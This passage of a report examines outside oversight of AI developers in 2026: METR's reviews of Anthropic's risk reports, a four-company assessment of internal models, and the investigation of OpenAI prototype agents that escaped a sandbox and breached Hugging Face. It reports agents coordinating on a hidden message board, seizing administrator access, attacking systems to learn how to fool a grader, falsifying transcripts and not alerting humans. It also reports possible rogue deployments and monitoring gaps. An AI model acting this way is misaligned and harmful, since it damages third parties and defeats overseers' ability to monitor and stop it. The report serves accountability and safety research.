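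METR wrote two versions of this review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report after seeing the criticism. One of the 16 participants had never directly answered the key question, even after Anthropic followed up, so the accurate result was 15 people saying "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR counted this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The report also slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements in the question. METR sent Anthropic both versions on 27 April. In the original, METR assessed the report as it then stood, and in the updated version it dropped these two points on the assumption that Anthropic would fix them.

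METR recommends the original version to readers. That is the right choice, because in the updated version METR finds no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence and mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the company got wrong before a reviewer caught it. In 2025 METR had published only a final version, with a footnote giving the number of issues it had raised earlier.

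Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, though it could have blocked its publication. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Misalignment in high-stakes settings, October 2026

Anthropic's next full risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, described its models as of 15 July. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", as a security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

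The section on misalignment dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable internal-only model, which Anthropic called "Model 2". Much of the argument concerned internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Outsiders had the least visibility into that internal use.

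Anthropic's argument had three layers. First, its models probably lacked "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Second, judging by experience with earlier models, training methods and alignment test results, it was very unlikely that Anthropic had missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Third, if a model did turn out to be misaligned in some way, monitoring and other safeguards had a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe. Roughly speaking, a catastrophe would require all three layers to fail, so a reader could doubt two of them and still accept the conclusion.

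METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

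Limited capability is a real protection but a temporary one, because Anthropic and its competitors are trying to make each new model more capable. Good alignment or monitoring, by contrast, might carry over to the next model. It is also uncertain how limited the models under review are. Anthropic's own report acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. If a model hid some of its abilities during testing, that would undermine the reason METR gave for agreeing. Customer use of Mythos 5 gave outsiders some independent evidence, but they could assess Model 2 only by analogy with Mythos 5. That analogy is reasonable for a slightly stronger model and becomes less so as the gap grows.

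The reviewers had much less material than METR had in 2025. They based the review "solely" on the internal version of the risk report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning from the report, but could not establish whether its account of the tests and incidents was complete. Anthropic again had the power to veto publication or redact any part of the text, but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

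Even so, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and after reading them METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There is a good reason not to publish such examples in full, since anyone trying to evade the monitoring, including a model that later trains on the text, could learn from them. But the omission would have given readers of the public report too favourable a view of a safeguard that matters a great deal for internal use, and they would not have known this without METR. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found that the redactions took little of value away from the public.

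### What a reviewer can learn from evidence the company selects

Document review is good at exposing weak arguments. For example, METR could see without access to a model that a survey whose lowest option is "less than 50%" cannot show that a risk is very low. A reviewer can also tell the public whether passages withheld from them affect the report's conclusions, which outsiders could not otherwise know.

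A less obvious benefit of outside review is that companies check their own records more carefully when they have to show them to someone. METR's question about training pressure in 2025 led Anthropic to correct its own answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar example. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and had found three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

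The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's reviews of that model in March and May had relied partly on the lack of reported problems from its public use. The break-in happened in a test before release, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven months inside the company that holds the records. A lack of known incidents is weak evidence unless somebody has searched well, and a reviewer who sees only the company's report cannot tell how well the company searched.

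A reviewer also has little defence against a company that wants to mislead it. Anthropic decided which models the reports covered, which evidence they included, and when METR received them. METR could ask for more, and in 2025 it asked for a lot, but it mostly had to accept the answers. No published evidence suggests that Anthropic gave METR false answers, and the company's mistake about training pressure looks honest, since it corrected the mistake. But a procedure that works with a cooperative developer provides much less assurance when the developer stands to lose a lot from an unfavourable review.

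The writer SE Gyges takes a harsher view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The point about authority is hard to dispute. METR said publicly in May that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate and in October that another was far from adequate, but Anthropic did not have to change how it used its models in either case. The charge of closeness is harder to reconcile with the reviews, which are blunter than one would expect from a reviewer under the company's influence, though social ties could still affect which questions a reviewer thinks to ask.

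Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent reviewer would face a difficulty, because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The October review fits her description. METR and Anthropic both called the risk "low" but disagreed about most of the reasons, and no accepted test could have resolved the disagreement.

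### More access and more redactions

Anthropic announced different terms for future work five days before METR published its October review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings but has given up its veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent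 chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), returned to automated research, this time in the August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

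The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by describing what Anthropic removed. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential material could help its competitors develop AI faster. In 2025, METR had seen a moderate amount of evidence and the public had seen nearly all of the argument. Under the new terms, METR sees far more evidence, and it includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are significantly uncertain about what it means. Outside experts who might interpret that evidence differently cannot see it.

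## METR's 2026 pilot assessment of four companies' internal models

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used them. METR wrote the assessment itself, whereas its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from the company's own argument. METR published the assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report*, on 19 May.

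METR had announced the plan the previous autumn in its *Progress Report* (2025), which was written partly to attract donations. The report proposed to assess each company periodically "as an entity (as opposed to focusing on a single model)" and to combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. The assessments would cover loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. METR traced the idea to its work on GPT-5 in August 2025, when it asked whether that model, or models soon to follow it, could cause such a catastrophe.

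### What the companies provided

METR first had to agree on terms with the companies. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the work that followed involved technical access to each company's models, a review of non-public information about the models and the measures for controlling them, and written reports.

All four companies let METR query their models and see the models' chains of thought. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and set eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete versions of this task that would take people weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They did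 much worse at problems that required strategic judgement or stealth.

The companies also told METR how their staff used agents. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes some of the answers. Anthropic reported that AI wrote a large share of its code. Google reported AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI called it "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows". None of these answers contains a number, but OpenAI published much more precise figures about itself in the autumn. METR also learned that agents often had permissions comparable to human employees', and it knew of no company with strict rules about human oversight of the agents' actions.

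METR could not have obtained some of the information by prompting the models. It used details of the models' architecture to establish that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning steps without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained this written reasoning to look legible. METR had weaker evidence for this claim, since a company can be wrong about its own training, as Anthropic was in 2025 when it first answered METR's question about pressure on chains of thought.

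Companies also reported incidents privately. METR combined these with published cases and cheating in its own tests, and documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived people, or both. Rob Wiblin describes one in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI risk. Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had the password for, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for somebody offering a free AI model, and used that model instead.

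Only Anthropic let a METR researcher, David Rein, work on its premises, in a three-week exercise. METR therefore knew more about how Anthropic's safeguards worked in practice than about the other three companies' safeguards, so a weakness found at Anthropic doesn't suggest that the others were better protected.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. Meyers, in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings*, written for clients of the law firm he heads, called the main finding reassuring, while Secure AI Now took it as grounds for legislation. Wiblin's summary left out "plausibly",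 which matters because METR was judging what agents could do. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### What the companies could and could not approve

METR first wrote a private report for each company, based on its tests and analysis. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. METR then published a single report of more than 300 pages on all four companies, each of which could redact material from its own appendix. Participants "had no editorial control", METR wrote in a thread reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR had better terms in this assessment than in its later review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

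A company could keep a fact out of the public report, but it could not change the judgement METR had based on that fact. Readers may therefore see a conclusion without the evidence that supports it. Secure AI Now says METR clearly documented the redactions, so readers could at least see where evidence was missing.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, has since said that the public part of the assessment matters even to the companies, because competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private and learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what each publishes. For example, Meta can learn from METR's assessment of Google's safeguards only if Google lets METR publish the details. She adds that published evidence lets other scientists judge the assessor and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring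 a friendly one.

According to Secure AI Now, any of the companies could also leave the process with no public record that it had taken part. This right may have mattered more than redaction. The newsletter doesn't say how late a company could leave. If it could leave after reading its private report, a company with alarming results could easily have kept them from the public, and the four that stayed may have been those whose results were least alarming. Readers also can't rule out that a fifth company started and withdrew.

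### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR's pilot assessed each company during a particular period, including the models it was using, the work it gave them, what they could access, and how staff would notice if something went wrong. An assessor can repeat this a few months later, when the models have changed, and compare the results. In an ordinary test before release, an assessor examines what one model can do and how it tends to behave. The result applies to that version, and the company can use it to decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards.

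METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could carry out, and motive is why it might try. Testing the model provides evidence about both, but opportunity depends on the company. Wiblin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, that Google planned a similar rule, and that he knew of none at Meta. The same model would be more dangerous at a company where one employee's permissions were enough to access the weights, and an assessor who examined only the model would not discover this difference.

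A company-level assessment can also cover models that are never released. It can include incidents from months of real work, which a week of testing is unlikely to reproduce, and it can reveal trends, such as staff giving agents more permissions over time.

The pilot dealt with agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. It did not focus on theft of weights, secret misuse by employees, or customers who want help with a weapon. A test at release is better for assessing that last risk because it can examine the exact version the public will use, with its safeguards in place. METR has continued to run release tests, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

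Periodic assessment can also miss what happens between rounds. Wiblin describes METR's method as suited to a check every six months. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos in February 2026, and by June the company had a successor, so a model can be introduced and replaced within one such interval. 80,000 Hours noted that METR did not say whether it tested Mythos, which arrived inside Anthropic during the pilot. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pilot's results apply to the model that most worried Anthropic that spring.

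The findings also soon became dated. METR warned in May that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", and by July OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test. The breakout does not refute the report's judgement, which covered February and March, but anyone who relied on the report in July was relying on evidence about older models.

METR calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" than tests at release for judging the risks of misalignment. The argument is strong for that risk, since misaligned agents can do damage wherever they have access, and their most valuable access is inside the developer. But a release gives an assessor some leverage, because the company has to make a decision by a certain date. No such decision depended on the pilot, so a company could read its private report and change nothing.

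### Evidence from four volunteers

The pilot counters a common doubt about outside access, that companies would refuse it for fear of their secrets reaching competitors. All four companies had reason to fear this, yet they let the same small organisation test their best internal models during the same two months. Money was not a serious obstacle either. In late 2025 METR estimated that it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, including risk assessment, which is a trivial sum for any of these companies.

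The pilot is weaker evidence that the companies would cooperate with an assessor they knew less well. METR had been testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since GPT-4 and the first Claude in 2023. It takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, although it discloses that companies give it free use of their models. It also had procedures for protecting confidential information. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. A new assessor, or a regulator with the power to impose fines, might get much less cooperation.

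Holding such information makes an assessor a more attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). A company that wanted to refuse access could cite these incidents, but it would have to explain why four of the largest developers had accepted the risk.

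Several important developers took no part, including Elon Musk's xAI and Amazon in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. METR's progress report doesn't say whether it invited any of them, so their absence is not evidence that they refused. Both US companies have dealt with METR, which lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments and says xAI has given it model access. METR has tested released models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement, but it can't do this with internal-only models.

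### Whether METR has repeated it

In May, Wiblin said that METR would repeat the exercise later in the year with any companies willing to take part. There is no sign so far that METR has repeated it with all four companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and another that ran from August to October 2026. The second exercise's dates match those of METR's assessment of research acceleration, which covered only Anthropic.

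That assessment studied a narrower question than the pilot, in more depth. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of pace is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

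No test of a single model can measure a company's rate of progress, so in this respect METR has kept to the pilot's approach. But it has examined fewer companies in more depth, and the public can't compare Anthropic's figure with an equivalent one for a competitor. METR has also published work on OpenAI's internal monitoring and on the July intrusion at Hugging Face. On 5 December 2026, METR's home page featured no newer assessment of internal models at Google or Meta.

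## OpenAI's internal-only prototype and the Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026, soon after METR's pilot, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. In July, agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. One of the research models was responsible for most of the incident. OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in a week after the attack. It then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, on terms it largely controlled.

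### A model that a release test would not have reached

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it did so. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the main model involved as a research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of employees used it, for internal research. In their report on the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on Sol.

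Roughly one in twenty of the attacking agents ran on Sol, which outside testers at METR had examined in June. OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers by default cover only models it intends to release, which did not include the prototype. The public could not have known this at first. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the prototype "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a coming product. A week later, it added that the model was an internal-only prototype that it had never intended to release.

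An outside test of the prototype might have missed the danger anyway. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some had budgets that let them run for days. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198. A week of ordinary testing would be unlikely to reproduce these conditions. An outsider would probably have learned more by asking OpenAI's staff, some of whom had seen the first signs of trouble by late May.

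### Two months of warning signs

The agents were supposed to work alone. During training in May, however, some of them began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. The main events, from OpenAI's published accounts, were these:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI sees instances of both |
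| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI finds that agents took administrator control of the service, and rebuilds it | Incident responders; the vendor hears of the flaw on 6 July |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests; agents set up a new board and get back onto the internet | No alert that OpenAI has described |
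| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI, which is asking as a customer |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

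Poor communication inside the company contributed to the failure. The on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Those leaders treated the outage as a security problem with one service. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumed two days later.

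OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have prompted it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

How OpenAI found out is also worrying, because the alert of 19 July had nothing directly to do with Hugging Face. It was triggered by agents that had turned to OpenAI's own research infrastructure after 13 July and had administrator access to one of its computing clusters by 19 July. While investigating the alert, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own case. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role, or have heard of it first from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. By then Hugging Face had already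 contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The next day it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

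### What the outside investigators could examine

Three days after the disclosure, AI executives were publicly asking for more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It had hired the security company CrowdStrike, which assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, to help check what the agents had done to computer systems. On 29 July, OpenAI reached a separate agreement with METR and Redwood Research for a study of the agents' behaviour. Redwood is a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR.

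The day before, METR had published a description of what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The agreement with OpenAI provided for much less, although OpenAI later supplied more data than it had at first:

| Thorough investigation, as METR described it | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Investigators run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No ability to query the prototype |
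| Complete transcripts of the relevant incidents | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, nearly all from 7 July or later |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| An account of root causes, and of whether the developer's fixes address them | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, over three visits |

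METR had also written that starting with narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, so the smaller study was consistent with its proposal. But neither organisation announced a fuller outside investigation in its account of the smaller study.

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators thought it had, because agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it also places part of the cause outside OpenAI.

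OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the shared service that day, and the end date because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits are reasonable for a study of the Hugging Face attack alone, but they excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own cluster up to 19 July. They also excluded the part that a second internal-only model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, played in that compromise. Even within the agreed dates, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July.

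The scope also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI says, for example, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Based on preliminary experiments, it also says that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The investigators had no mandate to check either claim, though both bear on whether something similar could happen again.

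OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the prototype either. This restriction was a sensible precaution for a model that had just attacked two companies, but it meant that the investigators could study only what the model had already done. They could not vary a task to see whether an agent would have alerted a human if it had an easy way to do so, or whether it would have gone further under other conditions.

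### How two days became six

The original plan was a single visit of about two days, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a complete copy of the main message board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

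On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would take substantial extra time. During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. They took a random sample of messages and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found few. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

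OpenAI then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI had found the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. This time it used a simpler, broader search for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. The investigators repeated their check and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the new set. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July.

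The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had at first taken for a stage of some collective project, was the name of one of the main agents involved.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Experts who spoke to Fortune in early August estimated that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for its own investigation.

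Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They did notice that it made ordinary errors and tended to take the attackers' side. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Findings that depend on searching for rare behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, are therefore less certain than the counts of agents and messages.

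### What OpenAI kept out of the published report

Under the agreement, the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

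The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty "for IP [intellectual property] reasons". The investigators paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from the agents' own words. They left out at least one paraphrase because they were too unsure what the original meant. The limit matters because the agents wrote in a clipped private shorthand, and another expert might have interpreted ambiguous passages differently than the investigators did.

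OpenAI also removed details of how long the transcripts were and how large the agents' budgets were, again for IP reasons. (A later section discusses what such redactions suggest about its motives.) The redaction most relevant to outside scrutiny is in the answer to the first of the seven questions, which asked whether the models were deployed internally or used only for testing. The published answer is that OpenAI called the prototype a research model not intended for production, with a note that OpenAI had redacted context about how it trained and used the model. Whether the prototype generated training data for models that customers would later use was out of scope. OpenAI's own report adds only that a few staff used the prototype for internal research. Outsiders still can't tell whether the prototype did privileged tasks of the kind Charnock and colleagues describe.

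### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the investigators published on the same day, 26 August. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

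OpenAI first said, in July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this account. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them for cheating. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

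*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post of the same day, includes the point about the imagined scorer, while the company's technical report still describes agents trying to steal solutions. The difference matters for safety because a model that spends days trying to deceive whatever checks its conduct threatens human oversight more directly than one that copies answers as a shortcut, even if the target this time was a piece of software.

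The accounts are harder to reconcile on the agents' attempts to falsify their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These entries were small tests and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had erased earlier entries. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither report explains this. The investigators could not address it because checking OpenAI's claims was outside their scope and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI had reviewed their text.

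Both accounts lack some basic facts. The investigators could not establish why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report does not include the exact prompt it gave the agents. The company did not answer her question about it.

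### Too narrow, and how independent?

Critics mostly praised the investigators but objected to the terms they worked under. Three people had six days to study a week of activity, although the misbehaviour had lasted from May until 19 July. They could not experiment on the main model or say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They relied on one of the attackers' models to read the evidence. Some critics argued that METR should have refused to take part without the records of how the agents first learned to coordinate.

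That last objection is partly right. The investigators could describe how the main July message board began, because they had the transcript of the agent that founded it. But OpenAI reports that the prototype was in training while the earlier board and unauthorised internet access existed, and that such behaviour earned rewards and became more severe as training went on. The habit therefore probably began during training in May and June, and the investigators did not see the training records from those months. Refusing to take part would not have given them those records, and it would have left the public with only OpenAI's account.

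Other critics objected to the word "independent". OpenAI chose the dates, could remove any non-public fact, and will decide whether to invite METR after the next incident. One critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

The investigators write in their report that OpenAI was forthcoming, supplied more data when they asked, and raised the limits on how fast they could process it. They call the exercise an excellent precedent, a phrase Greenblatt (2026) repeats in a summary for Redwood's website. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

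The footnote candidly concedes much of the critics' case. Readers can weigh the conclusions against the quoted evidence, but they cannot see which criticisms the investigators softened or which redactions they chose not to contest. But the investigators also contradicted OpenAI about the agents' motive and published the finding about false transcripts, which a compliant reviewer would probably have dropped. They described the missing evidence in enough detail for critics to build their case on it. The report looks trustworthy on the agreed questions, but those questions left out most of OpenAI's own conduct, including why staff who saw warning signs in May and June did not stop the tests.

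The worry about deterring invitations is realistic, since OpenAI could have investigated alone. But this argument always favours the company, because a developer has little reason to offer wider terms if investigators accept narrow ones in order to be invited again. Accepting narrow terms makes sense only if investigators gain more access each time, and here access did grow, from 80 selected transcripts to nearly all transcripts within three weeks.

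### What OpenAI changed, and what outsiders gained

OpenAI at first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let projects resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

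OpenAI was also responding to Astra's possible Critical cyber abilities when it introduced these measures, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The most relevant change for internal-only models is in monitoring. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought mainly in staff's use of coding agents and in its most advanced training runs, not in every run where a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This rule depends on a model's capability, not on plans to release it, so it would cover a prototype like the one in July. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes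 that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI is also isolating risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems. It plans to test models for alignment throughout their lives, including those it uses only internally or to train other models. A new protocol for misalignment incidents will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test, which fairly directly addresses the confusion of late June and early July.

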